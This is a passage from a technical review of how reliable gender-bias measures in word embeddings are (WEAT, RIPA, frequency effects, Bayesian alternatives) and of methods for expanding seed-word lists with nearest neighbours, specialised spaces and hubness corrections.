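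The reproduction also reports a large difference in coherence that its text does not discuss. In the newspaper embeddings, male and female kinship words such as *brother* and *sister* had a coherence of 0.968. Two lists of first names, beginning with *John, Paul, Mike, Kevin* and *Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah*, had a coherence of 0.093. Both pairs of lists are supposed to represent men and women, but in this corpus the names, which are similar to those in WEAT's career test, hardly differed along the direction meant to separate them.

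### Ten base pairs and 320 professions

A base pair has only one word on each side, so its score should be especially sensitive to the choice of words. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured this sensitivity by scoring 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and checking how often the pairs agreed on whether a profession leaned male or female.

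They did this with three scoring rules. The simplest is the association score with one word in each attribute set. The second is the relational inner product association (RIPA), which *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proposed as a replacement for WEAT. It projects a word onto the base pair but keeps the original lengths of the word vectors. The third, the neighbourhood measure, is the number of female-leaning words minus the number of male-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours in a list of gender-neutral words.

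Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among the ten word pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when the pairs agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 for the association score, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood measure. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs under the association score and RIPA, and fewer than 15 per cent did under the neighbourhood measure. Under RIPA, for example, *surgeon* leaned male with *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*.

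Some of the flips surely happened because the professions had scores near zero, where a tiny change reverses the sign. But the sizes of the scores changed too. Zhang and colleagues compared these changes with the standard deviation of the scores of 48,088 common words. On average, between 66 and 71 per cent of changes of base pair moved a profession's score by at least one such standard deviation.

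The geometry makes such disagreement likely. The ten difference vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.00 for randomly chosen words, so they clearly point partly in a common direction. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two lines 60 degrees apart would put a word on the same side two times in three, a kappa of about 0.33. The measured values of 0.42 and 0.45 are not far above that.

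Spelling matters almost as much as the choice of pair. When Zhang and colleagues compared each base pair with its capitalised form, the average agreement was between 0.39 and 0.43. For *gal* and *guy* against *Gal* and *Guy*, agreement was 0.03 under the association score. Scores are just as sensitive to the form of the target word. With the pair *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leans male and *surgeons* leans female.

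They also checked the measures against words whose gender is known, such as *lioness* and *rooster*. Average agreement with the correct answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. The test list has faults that weaken this result. It includes *dog* as a male word and *duck* as a female one, although most writers use both for animals of either sex. Agreement was mostly lower, at 0.17 to 0.19, for 58 words describing stereotyped traits, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*.

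RIPA scores still depend on the base pair. When Zhang and colleagues replaced *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen*, 91 of the 320 professions changed direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that this replacement would have a negligible effect, because any pair with roughly the same difference vector would give nearly the same score. In real embeddings, the two difference vectors don't match closely enough for that to hold. With the same base pair, RIPA and the plain association score agreed at 0.83, so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice between these two formulas.

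### Three kinds of reliability

The most favourable evidence comes from Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They borrowed their statistics from psychological testing, where a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results under conditions that shouldn't matter. They used two algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe, and three sets of texts: Wikipedia articles, a Reddit science forum and a Reddit history forum. For each combination of algorithm and texts, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training (unrelated to seed words). They then scored thousands of words with 23 gender pairs and the three rules Zhang and colleagues used.

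| What varied | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed in training | Intraclass correlation | Above 0.6 for most words and base pairs |
| The scoring rule | Intraclass correlation | Low for most words and base pairs |
| The base pairs, or the target words within a list | Cronbach's alpha | Mostly 0.7 or higher, which is usually considered acceptable |

Retraining changes the scores little if the words are common. In one set of Wikipedia embeddings, the share of words with an intraclass correlation below 0.5 was 0.01 per cent among 10,000 frequent words and 0.1 per cent in the full vocabulary. Singular base pairs, such as *boy* and *girl*, were more stable than their plurals.

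The disagreement between scoring rules is harder to interpret. The three rules' scores for target words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so the rules put words in a broadly similar order. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in scale. Zhang and colleagues calculated a standard deviation of 0.053 for the association score and 0.431 for the neighbourhood measure. Du and colleagues suggest that the rules capture different aspects of bias.

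Their finding on base pairs seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of a total or average, and it rises with the number of items. If k items vary equally and have an average correlation r with each other, then

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 23 base pairs, an average correlation of just 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7. So an average over 23 pairs can be dependable even if single pairs often disagree. This is a good reason to use many pairs rather than trust *she* and *he* alone.

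Du and colleagues calculated alpha for six eight-word target lists from Caliskan and colleagues, including science, mathematics and family. The calculation treats the base pairs as the cases, so alpha is high if the eight words' scores rise and fall together as the base pair changes, even if the scores themselves differ. One science word could lean male and another female with every pair, and alpha could still be close to 1. A high alpha therefore doesn't rule out a drop in d like the one from 1.65 to 1.09 when words on the list are replaced.

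The same list of mathematics words had a high alpha on the science forum but a low one on the history forum, where it also varied greatly with the algorithm and the scoring rule. Writers on a science forum presumably use *algebra* and *geometry* more uniformly than writers on a history forum do.

### Unequal frequencies

Some of the instability has a cause that a researcher can count. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT can give a word a nonzero score merely because one attribute word is more common than the other. With one attribute word on each side, x and y, the association score of w is

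cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1/‖w‖) · (w·x/‖x‖ − w·y/‖y‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector and w·x is the dot product. Suppose that w has no preference between x and y once one allows for how common each of them is. In a skip-gram embedding that reproduced its statistics perfectly, the dot products w·x and w·y would then be equal. But the formula divides them by the lengths of x and y, and a vector's squared length depends roughly linearly on the logarithm of the word's frequency. The score is zero only if the two lengths are equal, which requires equal frequencies.

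For example, if w has length 2, both dot products are 3, and the attribute vectors have lengths 5 and 4, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.375. The neutral word then scores −0.075, which is further from zero than any of the eight scores in the worked example. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but their derivation supports a weaker claim, because the error can push a score in either direction and may partly cancel when WEAT subtracts one target set from the other.

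They also showed how someone could choose attribute words to get a result they want. *Door* is more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*. The effect size is 2, the maximum, in both cases. With one word in each target set, the gap between the two scores also determines their standard deviation, so the size of the gap doesn't affect the result. When the attribute words were *womanly* and *manly*, the scores for *dog* and *cat* differed by only 0.001, and the effect size was still 2.

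Ethayarajh and colleagues call such results highly significant, with p = 0, but p is 0 only because the original formula uses a strict inequality. If the formula counted the observed split, p could not be below 0.5 here. The change of direction is still real, and it came from swapping one ordinary pair of gender words for another. Manipulating the score would be harder with eight words in each set, but a permutation test would not reveal the attempt.

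Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the frequency problem usually goes unnoticed for gender because most words have a partner of roughly equal frequency, such as *boy* and *girl*. Those two do match, but the pronouns, which are far more common, do not. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted WEAT's gender words in the English Wikipedia. *He* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million, while *his* occurs 9.6 million times and *hers* fewer than 6,000. The eight male words together occur about three times as often as the eight female ones.

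They then scored every word that occurs at least 100 times in that Wikipedia text, about 222,000 words, against these two lists. Frequent words leaned male on average in both GloVe and skip-gram embeddings, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. Common words might really occur in more male contexts on Wikipedia. To test this, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of the corpus five times and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling leaves each word's frequency unchanged but destroys all its associations. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

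How far frequency shifts a score depends on how common the target word is. An equal shift in every score would leave d unchanged, just as adding 0.10 to all eight scores left it at 1.65. But a test whose science words are much more frequent than its arts words could show science as more male even in a text without any meaning.

Valentini and colleagues compared these scores with a measure that doesn't use vectors, the logarithm of P(w|A)/P(w|B). It compares how likely w is to occur near the words in A and near those in B. This measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male bias across the frequency range. It counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses associations that reach a word through its synonyms.

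In a related experiment, the same group changed the frequency of a single word. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing *he* until the word occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* still occurred more than three million times. Because the deletions were random, *he* kept its typical contexts. The researchers then retrained the embeddings and scored more than 4,000 words by their similarity to *she* minus their similarity to *he*.

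In GloVe, frequent target words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare ones towards the rarer pronoun. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In FastText, which builds vectors from parts of words, all words' scores shifted towards female together. In skip-gram embeddings, mainly the frequent words moved. Valentini and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared *african* with *european* and *rich* with *poor*.

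Cutting *he* to 10,000 occurrences makes it about a thousand times rarer, and *he* is never that rare in natural text. But *his* is about 1,700 times as common as *hers* in the same Wikipedia, and both words are on WEAT's lists, where each makes up an eighth of its set.

### Modelling each word pair

WEAT reduces a table of cosines to a few averages before testing for bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that this creates false confidence because it discards the spread among the individual cosines. They simulated a WEAT test with eight words in each set and no bias, drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution. They picked out one sample with an effect size of d = 1.27 and report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 such simulations gave a value at least as extreme.

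That percentage doesn't fit the simulation they describe. If all the cosines are independent, so are the 16 association scores, and by an ordinary t-test the chance of a d beyond 1.27 in either direction is below one per cent. Averaging alone therefore does not make large effects common when there is no bias. The individual cosines are still worth examining, because they can show whether a result comes from the whole list or from a few words.

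Their alternative treats every pairing of two words as a separate data point. For religion, they paired 15 words such as *rabbi*, *church* and *quran* with 11 stereotype words such as *greedy* and *violent*, which gives 165 cosine distances (1 minus the cosine). They added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of non-stereotyped words for people and their activities. The model estimates how far each religious word lies, on average, from the stereotypes of its own religion, from those of other religions, and from each control list. It assumes that the individual words' averages vary around a common mean, so the estimates for words with little data also draw on data from the other words. It gives a range of plausible values for each average distance instead of one score.

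The control lists showed that a distance that looks suspicious by itself may be ordinary for the embedding. Manzini and colleagues had treated an average distance of 0.859 between religious words and stereotypes as a sign of bias, because unrelated words should have a distance of 1. But only 56 per cent of the pairings with neutral words, such as *hamburger* and *attic*, were at least that close to 1.

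Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to embeddings trained on Google News, on GloVe's text collection and on Reddit.

| Word list | What the model found |
|---|---|
| WEAT's flowers and insects | The associated words were somewhat closer than neutral words, by a very small margin |
| WEAT's mathematics and arts words, on Reddit | No systematic difference |
| Religion | Words were no closer to their own stereotype than to those of other religions |
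| Race | The same; on Reddit, all the stereotypes were closer than the control words |
| Gender | Male and female stereotypes were about equally close; on Reddit, both had a distance of about 0.6, against about 0.9 for the control words |

They conclude that short word lists usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. The gender result suggests caution about that conclusion. The model has a separate average for each gender word but none for each stereotype word, so it treats the distance from *nurse* to *she* and the distance from *nurse* to *he* as unrelated measurements. If *nurse* lies close to all words for people, both distances are small, and the variation among stereotype words hides the difference between them. WEAT first subtracts one distance from the other, which removes this variation. A small but consistent lean could therefore show up in WEAT but not in the model.

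The choice of words matters in the control lists too. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose their neutral words by intuition, and their list includes *parable*, *epistles* and *eid*, none of which is neutral in a test for religious bias.

### Whether large effects survive

A defender of WEAT can reply that the original effects were too large for any sensible change of a few words to overturn. The worked example partly supports this, since replacing one science word lowered d by a third but left science as the more male set. A single replacement would reverse the order only if the new word scored below −0.27, more than four times as far from zero as any other word in the example. The consistent results for the romance reviews, and the high alphas that Du and colleagues found for averages over many base pairs, also suggest that some patterns don't depend on any single word.

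The reply works best for broad claims about direction, such as the claim that science words lean more male than arts words in a given embedding. It does not extend to the exact size of d, or to the lean of a single profession, which often changed with the base pair. It is weakest for comparisons between two corpora, or between an embedding before and after an attempt to remove its bias, because the difference being measured may be smaller than the difference that changing the list makes. Even the preference for flowers over insects, one of WEAT's largest effects, was no longer clear with some of the lists España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño collected from volunteers.

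An effect can also persist across many lists because they all share a fault. Researchers copy seed words from each other, and nearly every English gender list has *he* on one side and *she* on the other. In the shuffled Wikipedia, frequent words were closer to the male words even though the text no longer had any meaning, and Valentini and colleagues expect the same from any lists whose words differ in frequency. Replacing *brother* with *uncle* would not remove such an effect.

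## Expanding a list with nearest neighbours, step by step

Longer lists make a score depend less on any single word, but they are hard to write by hand, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's volunteers found. A program can instead find extra words by searching a vector space for the nearest neighbours of the seed words. *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) describes a short procedure for this.

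### The procedure

The program needs the seed words of every set in the test, a number k, and a similarity-specialised space. This is an embedding that someone has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and words that are merely related, or opposite, lie further apart. The program then works through one set at a time:

1. Take a seed word and find its vector in the specialised space.
2. Compare it with every other word in the vocabulary and keep the k words with the highest cosine similarity.
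3. Discard any candidate that is a seed word of another set in the same test. If *man* retrieves *woman*, for example, and *woman* is a female seed word, it does not join the male list.
4. Repeat this for the other seed words in the set, then merge the candidates and remove duplicates.

Lauscher and colleagues used k = 4 for the test on science and arts, which has eight words per set, and k = 2 for the test on flowers and insects, whose lists were already longer. The science list gained words such as *biophysics*, *electrochemistry* and *astrometry*, and the arts list gained *poem*, *concerto* and *theatre*. In an appendix, Lauscher and colleagues print the added words for every k from 2 to 5. Counting them gives these totals:

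| k | Science | Arts | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 29 | 25 |
| 5 | 29 | 35 | 34 | 33 |

With k = 4, eight seed words can add at most 32 words. The male and female lists fall short of that partly because several seed words retrieve the same neighbours. The science and arts lists probably fall short because some seed words retrieved nothing. Their totals for k = 4 are 24 and 28, exactly four words for each of six science words and seven arts words, and the same pattern holds for k = 2 and k = 3. *Einstein*, *NASA* and *Shakespeare* are the only capitalised seed words, and all three are missing from the paper's plots of the vectors. The vocabulary seems to have had no entries for them in that spelling. Anyone who runs the procedure should match the spelling of the seed words to the vocabulary and have the program report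 every seed word it can't find.

The expanded lists need editing before they can be used in WEAT, which requires target sets of equal size. The expansion added 24 science words and 28 arts words, so someone has to trim the longer list. The program discards only the seed words of other sets, so it can add the same new word to two opposing lists, as it did with *parent* in the male and female lists.

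### Why an ordinary embedding retrieves opposites

An ordinary embedding places words by their contexts, and opposites have very similar contexts. Writers use *man* and *woman* in the same kinds of sentence, so the two are close neighbours. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows this problem in GloVe by listing the nearest neighbours of three words before and after counter-fitting, an early form of specialisation.

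| Word | Neighbours in ordinary GloVe | Neighbours after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| *east* | *west, north, south, southeast, northeast* | *eastward, eastern, easterly* |
| *expensive* | *pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive* | *costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford* |
| *British* | *American, Australian, Britain, European, England* | *Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain* |

Expanding a list of words for wealth in ordinary GloVe could easily fill it with words for poverty. Discarding the seed words of the opposing set removes only the few opposites on that list. Counter-fitting removes the opposites in these examples, but the neighbours of *British* then include *London* and *BBC*, which are related to it rather than similar.

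A stricter similarity cut-off does not solve the problem, because an opposite can be closer than a synonym. In the table, *cheaper* ranks above *costly* as a neighbour of *expensive*. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer embeddings when they built a network of Turkish synonyms for *Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Although they had already trained their embedding model on synonym pairs, 1.3 billion pairs of terms had a cosine above 0.70 and needed further sorting. They trained a classifier to separate synonyms from opposites and from words of the same kind, such as *cat* and *dog*. After this filter and a check for contradictory answers, about 520 million pairs remained, or 40 per cent. This share is approximate, because the classifier makes mistakes and learned mostly from labels written by a language model.

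### How specialisation works

Specialisation starts with a finished embedding and lists of synonyms and antonyms from a thesaurus or similar resource. Counter-fitting then moves the vectors to reduce three penalties. With the distance d(u, w) defined as 1 − cos(u, w), the penalties for a single pair of words are

- antonyms: max(0, 1 − d(u, w))
- synonyms: d(u, w)
- words that were close together at the start: max(0, new distance − old distance)

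Suppose that *expensive* and *inexpensive* have a cosine of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3 and their penalty is 0.7, so the program pushes them apart. The penalty reaches zero when the vectors are at right angles, so opposites end up looking unrelated rather than pointing in opposite directions. The third penalty keeps a word's other neighbours close to it as it moves.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity, with instructions to give low scores to pairs that are related but not similar. The rank correlation between these ratings and GloVe's cosines rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

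Attract-Repel, from *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), also takes other words into account. It processes the thesaurus pairs in small batches. For a synonym pair, it finds the batch word closest to each member and requires the synonyms to be closer to each other than to those words, by a set margin. For an antonym pair, it requires the two words to be less similar to each other than either is to the batch word most distant from it.

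Both methods move only words that the thesaurus lists. In *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization*, Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2018) took about a million synonym pairs and 381,000 antonym pairs from Roget's Thesaurus and WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. These pairs covered 14.6 per cent of the 200,000 most frequent words in the fastText embedding. To reach the others, Ponti and colleagues first applied Attract-Repel to the listed words. They then trained a neural network to predict each listed word's new vector from its old one, and applied the network to the whole vocabulary. During training, a second network was trained to distinguish the predicted vectors from real specialised ones, which made the first network's predictions more like the real vectors. Lauscher and colleagues searched for neighbours in the space that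 this method produced from English fastText vectors.

The method works much better for words in the thesaurus. When the thesaurus contained nearly all the SimLex words, Attract-Repel raised fastText's correlation with the human ratings from 0.383 to 0.764. Ponti and colleagues then deleted every thesaurus pair that contained a test word. After that, Attract-Repel alone did not change the correlation, and the neural network raised it to 0.513, about a third of the earlier improvement. Slang, new technical terms and most names are not in a thesaurus, so expanding a list of such words will still add some opposites and loosely related words.

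Another of their experiments is closer to list expansion. A program searched the vector space for a simpler synonym to replace a difficult word in each of 500 sentences. It succeeded in 57.8 per cent of cases with ordinary fastText, 69.8 per cent with Attract-Repel, and 73.9 per cent with the full method. Ponti and colleagues also aligned Italian and German embeddings with the English ones and applied the English network to them, without using a thesaurus in either language. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.297 to 0.431 in Italian and from 0.417 to 0.525 in German. The procedure can therefore be used in languages without large thesauri, though the specialisation is weaker than in English.

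Another option is to take synonyms directly from WordNet instead of using vectors. Lauscher and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this retrieved far fewer of the words they wanted and that the candidates were less accurate. In *LEXpander*, Di Natale and Garcia (2023) compared several expansion methods by giving each one part of a published word list and checking how much of the rest it recovered. With a random 30 per cent of the words as seeds, WordNet recovered 7 per cent of the full list on average and ordinary fastText neighbours recovered 29 per cent, which supports the finding that WordNet retrieves fewer of the wanted words.

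The second complaint has less support. When Di Natale and Garcia asked people to judge the words added to a list of negative emotions, the judges accepted 63 per cent of WordNet's additions and 41 per cent of fastText's. For positive emotions, they accepted 41 and 28 per cent. However, Di Natale and Garcia did not test a specialised space like the one Lauscher and colleagues used. WordNet is one of the sources of that space, so the choice is partly between using its synonyms directly and using them to correct an embedding that covers many more words.

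### Added words for training, seed words for testing

Lauscher and colleagues expanded the lists to train methods that remove bias from an embedding. They trained on the added words alone and kept the seed words for testing. They report WEAT results only for the seed words, so their paper is not evidence that expansion makes a bias score more accurate or more stable.

One of the methods shows why they wanted more words. Generalized Bias-Direction Debiasing subtracts the vector of every arts word from the vector of every science word, finds the main direction b of these differences, and removes it from each vector x in the embedding:

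new x = x − (x · b) b

Eight science words and eight arts words give 64 difference vectors, one for each pair. The 24 added science words and 28 added arts words give 672. Another method, DebiasNet, trains a neural network to place science words and arts words at equal distances from the gender words.

Separate test words are useful because a method trained on the eight science words might move only those eight and leave *biology* where it was. WEAT would then show no bias on the original list, although most science words had not changed. If d falls on words that were not used in training, the correction must extend beyond the training words. In fastText, d for science and arts fell from 1.30 to 0.05 with DebiasNet and to 0.96 with the method that removes a direction.

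Using the same split, Lauscher and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the added science words from the added arts words, then had it sort the seed words. It sorted all of them correctly in the original fastText vectors and after DebiasNet. Removing the main direction lowered its accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. So DebiasNet had made the two groups about equally close to the gender words but left them easy to tell apart.

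The training and test words are not fully independent, even though they are in separate lists, because the program chose the training words for their closeness to the test words. The added flower words include the plurals of ten seed words, among them *tulips*, *daffodils* and *orchids*, and the added insect words include another twelve plurals. Training on *tulips* makes *tulip* an easier test, especially in fastText, where the two words share most of their character n-grams. Removing all inflected forms of the seed words from the training lists would make the test stricter. Holding out a whole subfield would make it stricter still, for example by training on words from physics and chemistry and testing on biology.

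Lauscher and colleagues published their expansion code and some example lists, but anyone repeating the experiments has to find the specialised vectors elsewhere. *DEBIE*, a later web platform from the same group (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021), avoids expansion in its classification test. It trains the classifier on all the target words except one, has it classify the remaining word, and repeats this for every word. Anyone who also uses the platform to remove bias should still supply different lists for the removal and the test.

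### A fixed number of neighbours or a cut-off

Taking the k nearest neighbours of each seed word always returns k words, even for a seed word with no real synonyms. A similarity cut-off returns only words that are close enough, which may be none for one seed word and dozens for another.

Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury (2016), in *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding*, tried to find a similarity cut-off that suits a whole embedding. They calculated that an English word in WordNet has 1.6 synonyms on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. They then used 100 varied words to find the cut-off above which a word has 1.6 neighbours on average. For skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia, this cut-off was 0.818 with vectors of 100 numbers, 0.756 with 200, 0.708 with 300 and 0.675 with 400. When they used these values to add related words to search queries, the results were as good as, or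 statistically indistinguishable from, those with the best cut-off they could find.

These cut-off values don't carry over to other kinds of embedding. In GPT-2, where even random vectors have an average cosine close to 1, a cut-off of 0.708 would let in almost every word. Cosines also change when someone retrains the same model on the same text. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that they changed more for the rare word *dwarfish* than for the common word *book*, and more at low similarities than at high ones. A candidate just above the cut-off may therefore drop out after retraining, and so may the last of k neighbours.

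Another drawback of a cut-off for a bias test is that it can change what the list is about. If *symphony* has twelve neighbours above the cut-off and *poetry* has two, the arts list becomes mainly a music list. A cut-off can also make lists very long. Di Natale and Garcia's ordinary fastText expansions, which used a cut-off, averaged 2,252 words, compared with 417 for the original lists.

The two rules work well together. Taking at most k neighbours per seed word limits each seed word's influence on the list, and dropping neighbours below a minimum similarity keeps out poor matches for seed words that have few synonyms. Tosun and colleagues used both rules, with up to 100 neighbours and a minimum of 0.70, before applying their classifier. For a short list that someone will review by hand, a k between 2 and 5 keeps the work manageable.

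### Neighbours of each word or of the average

A program can add up the seed vectors and search once around the sum, instead of searching around each seed word. Empath, whose list for domestic work included *mom*, does this. If all the seed vectors have length one, the search ranks candidates by their average cosine with the seed words. A candidate then needs to be fairly close to the whole list, whereas searching around each seed word admits any word very close to one seed.

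The difference matters most for ambiguous seed words. *Novel* is on the arts list as a noun, but its neighbours in the specialised space include *untried*, which fits the adjective. Suppose *untried* has a cosine of 0.7 with *novel* and 0.1 with six other arts words, while *verse* has 0.45 with all seven. A search around *novel* ranks *untried* above *verse*, but one around the sum of the seven words reverses that order, because *untried* has an average cosine of only 0.19 with them.

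Di Natale and Garcia tested both kinds of search on the same fastText vectors.

| Search | Share of the full list recovered | Average length | Additions accepted, negative emotions | Additions accepted, positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around each seed word | 29% | 2,252 | 41% | 28% |
| Around the sum | 22% | 1,293 | 47% | 35% |

The search around the sum gave shorter and somewhat cleaner lists. The margins of error for the accepted words overlap, and a shorter list may be cleaner simply because it stops earlier, so the advantage is uncertain. Searching around the sum also favours words near the centre of a category. For a science list that covers both chemistry and spaceflight, it may find general words such as *research* and miss the specialised vocabulary of either field. Lauscher and colleagues searched around each word, which kept more of that variety but also let in more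 stray meanings.

### One round or several

The program could also treat the added words as new seed words and search again. Eight seed words with k = 4 become at most 40 words after one round, 168 after two and 680 after three. Lauscher and colleagues stopped after one round.

More rounds of expansion bring semantic drift, in which each word is plausibly related to the one before it but the last has little in common with the first. Tosun and colleagues give a Turkish example that runs from *hot* to *spicy* to *pain* to *depression*. To prevent such chains, they let a term join a group only if it is a synonym of more than 51 per cent of the group's members. *Depression* might count as a synonym of *pain*, but it would be excluded because it is not a synonym of *hot* or *spicy*.

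Their groups are small, with a median of three terms, and consist of synonyms. The rule is too strict for most bias-test lists, which contain examples of a category. *Chemistry* and *astronomy*, for example, are both sciences but not synonyms. For a list of 40 words, a candidate would need links to at least 21 of them. A milder version would admit a word in later rounds only if it is also among the 100 nearest neighbours of at least two of the original seed words.

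### The embedding under test or another one

One reason to search in the embedding under test is that every candidate has a vector there. Another is that the neighbours reflect how the writers of the training text use words. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, searched there for the second reason, noting that *soft* may be more negative in writing about sport than in writing about toy animals. They placed words on a scale between two opposites, such as *good* and *bad*, and replaced each end of the scale with the average vector of that word and its ten nearest neighbours.

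To test this, they made 100 pairs from ten positive and ten negative words and used each pair to sort positive words from negative ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive word scores above a random negative one. Expansion raised the average AUC from 78.2 to 80.6 per cent and the lowest from 67.2 to more than 71.2 per cent. But *good* and *bad* alone reached 92.4 per cent, and all ten hand-picked words on each side reached 92.2. Adding neighbours improved poor pairs of seed words but did not make them as useful as a good pair. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) also warns that such neighbours can bring in opposites and unintended meanings.

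In a bias test, searching the embedding under test creates a further problem, because the bias itself helps to decide which words are neighbours. Let g be a gender direction of length one. The cosine of two word vectors of length one is then

cos(x, y) = (x · g)(y · g) + the similarity in all other directions

If *physics* has a value of 0.2 along g, its cosine with a candidate that also has 0.2 rises by 0.04, and its cosine with a candidate that has −0.2 falls by 0.04. When many candidates have nearly the same cosine, that gap of 0.08 can determine which four join the list. The expanded science list would then lean male partly because the search ranked male-leaning words higher. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) treats such neighbours as a separate form of bias. Its method, RAN-Debias, pushes a word away from neighbours whose similarity to it depends heavily on gender.

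Lauscher and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching in a separate, specialised space and running their tests on three other embeddings: CBOW (a word2vec algorithm), GloVe and fastText. But the specialised space was built from fastText vectors, and its training targeted synonyms and antonyms, not gender, so it probably kept some of fastText's gendered neighbours. A specialised space built from different text would be safer. If none is available, the list builder can search two embeddings and closely check the words found only in the search of the embedding under test.

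### Words that are neighbours of almost everything

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few words appear in a very large number of neighbour lists. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a free software package for measuring and reducing this effect, calls these words hubs and words that appear in no lists antihubs. If every word has k neighbours, words appear in k lists on average, so when hubs appear in more, other words must appear in fewer. An expansion program may add the same hub to several sets, but it can never add an antihub, even one that fits a set well.

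Counting how often each word appears among the neighbours of all the others shows how serious the problem is. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of words for piano playing, summarises these counts using skewness and the Robin Hood index. Skewness is high when a few words have very large counts. The Robin Hood index is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to go to different words for all words to appear equally often.

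A common correction is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which researchers developed for matching words between languages. It lowers the score of words that are close to everything:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r is a word's average cosine with its own nearest neighbours. When a program expands a single seed word x, r(x) is the same for every candidate y, so it can't affect their order and can be left out. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the seed word and an r of 0.58, while a more specific word has a cosine of 0.55 and an r of 0.40. The hub ranks higher by plain cosine. But when the score is twice the cosine minus r(y), the hub gets 1.20 − 0.58 = 0.62 and the specific word gets 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70, so the specific word ranks higher.

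Other corrections need more work than CSLS. *MINER* (2026), a paper on image search, notes that users must tune a setting of the inverted softmax on separate data. It also notes that mutual proximity, which estimates the probability that two points are close to each other, requires fitting a model to the distances. CSLS needs only a neighbourhood size, which *MINER* describes as having little influence on the results. *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (2014) reverses the search, choosing the candidate that ranks the seed word highest among its own neighbours, so a hub wins only if no better candidate exists. This can produce many ties, which need another rule to break them.

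Correction can also make short lists worse. In the piano study, which used a form of mutual proximity, retrieval became less accurate when the researchers looked at fewer neighbours than the number they had set for the correction. A builder who wants four neighbours per seed word should therefore compare the lists with and without correction. A hub is not always a mistake, since a word may have many neighbours because it is general. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have put much effort into reducing hubness and little into asking whether it is always a nuisance. In a bias test, the clearest warning sign is a word that the program retrieves for both opposing sets. The builder can find such words without special software by comparing the lists before merging them.

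## Wrong words that expansion brings in

A nearest-neighbour search returns words whether or not they belong on a list, so someone has to check the words it adds. Lauscher and colleagues printed all their added words in an appendix for two tests, one on gender with science and arts words, and one on flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. Their WEAT scores use only the seed words, but if WEAT were run on the expanded lists, any wrong word would count as much as a correct one.

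The appendix doesn't show which seed word each added word came from, but most are easy to infer. On the arts list, for example, the source of every added word is obvious.

### Second senses

With k = 4, the neighbours of *cricket* on the insect list are evidently *batsman*, *cricketing*, *wicket* and *bowler*, all from the sport. The neighbours of *hornet* seem to be *avenger*, *harrier*, *corsair* and *hellcat*, which are military aircraft, like the Hornet. The flower list contains *minaj*, *weeknd* and *macklemore*, probably because *azalea* is also the name of a rapper, Iggy Azalea.

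For this test, Lauscher and colleagues used k = 2, which added 34 words to the insects. Twelve are plurals of seed words. Another ten come from a different sense of a seed word:

- *batsman* and *cricketing*, from the sport
- *avenger* and *harrier*, from the aircraft
- *flit* and *scoot*, from the verb *fly*
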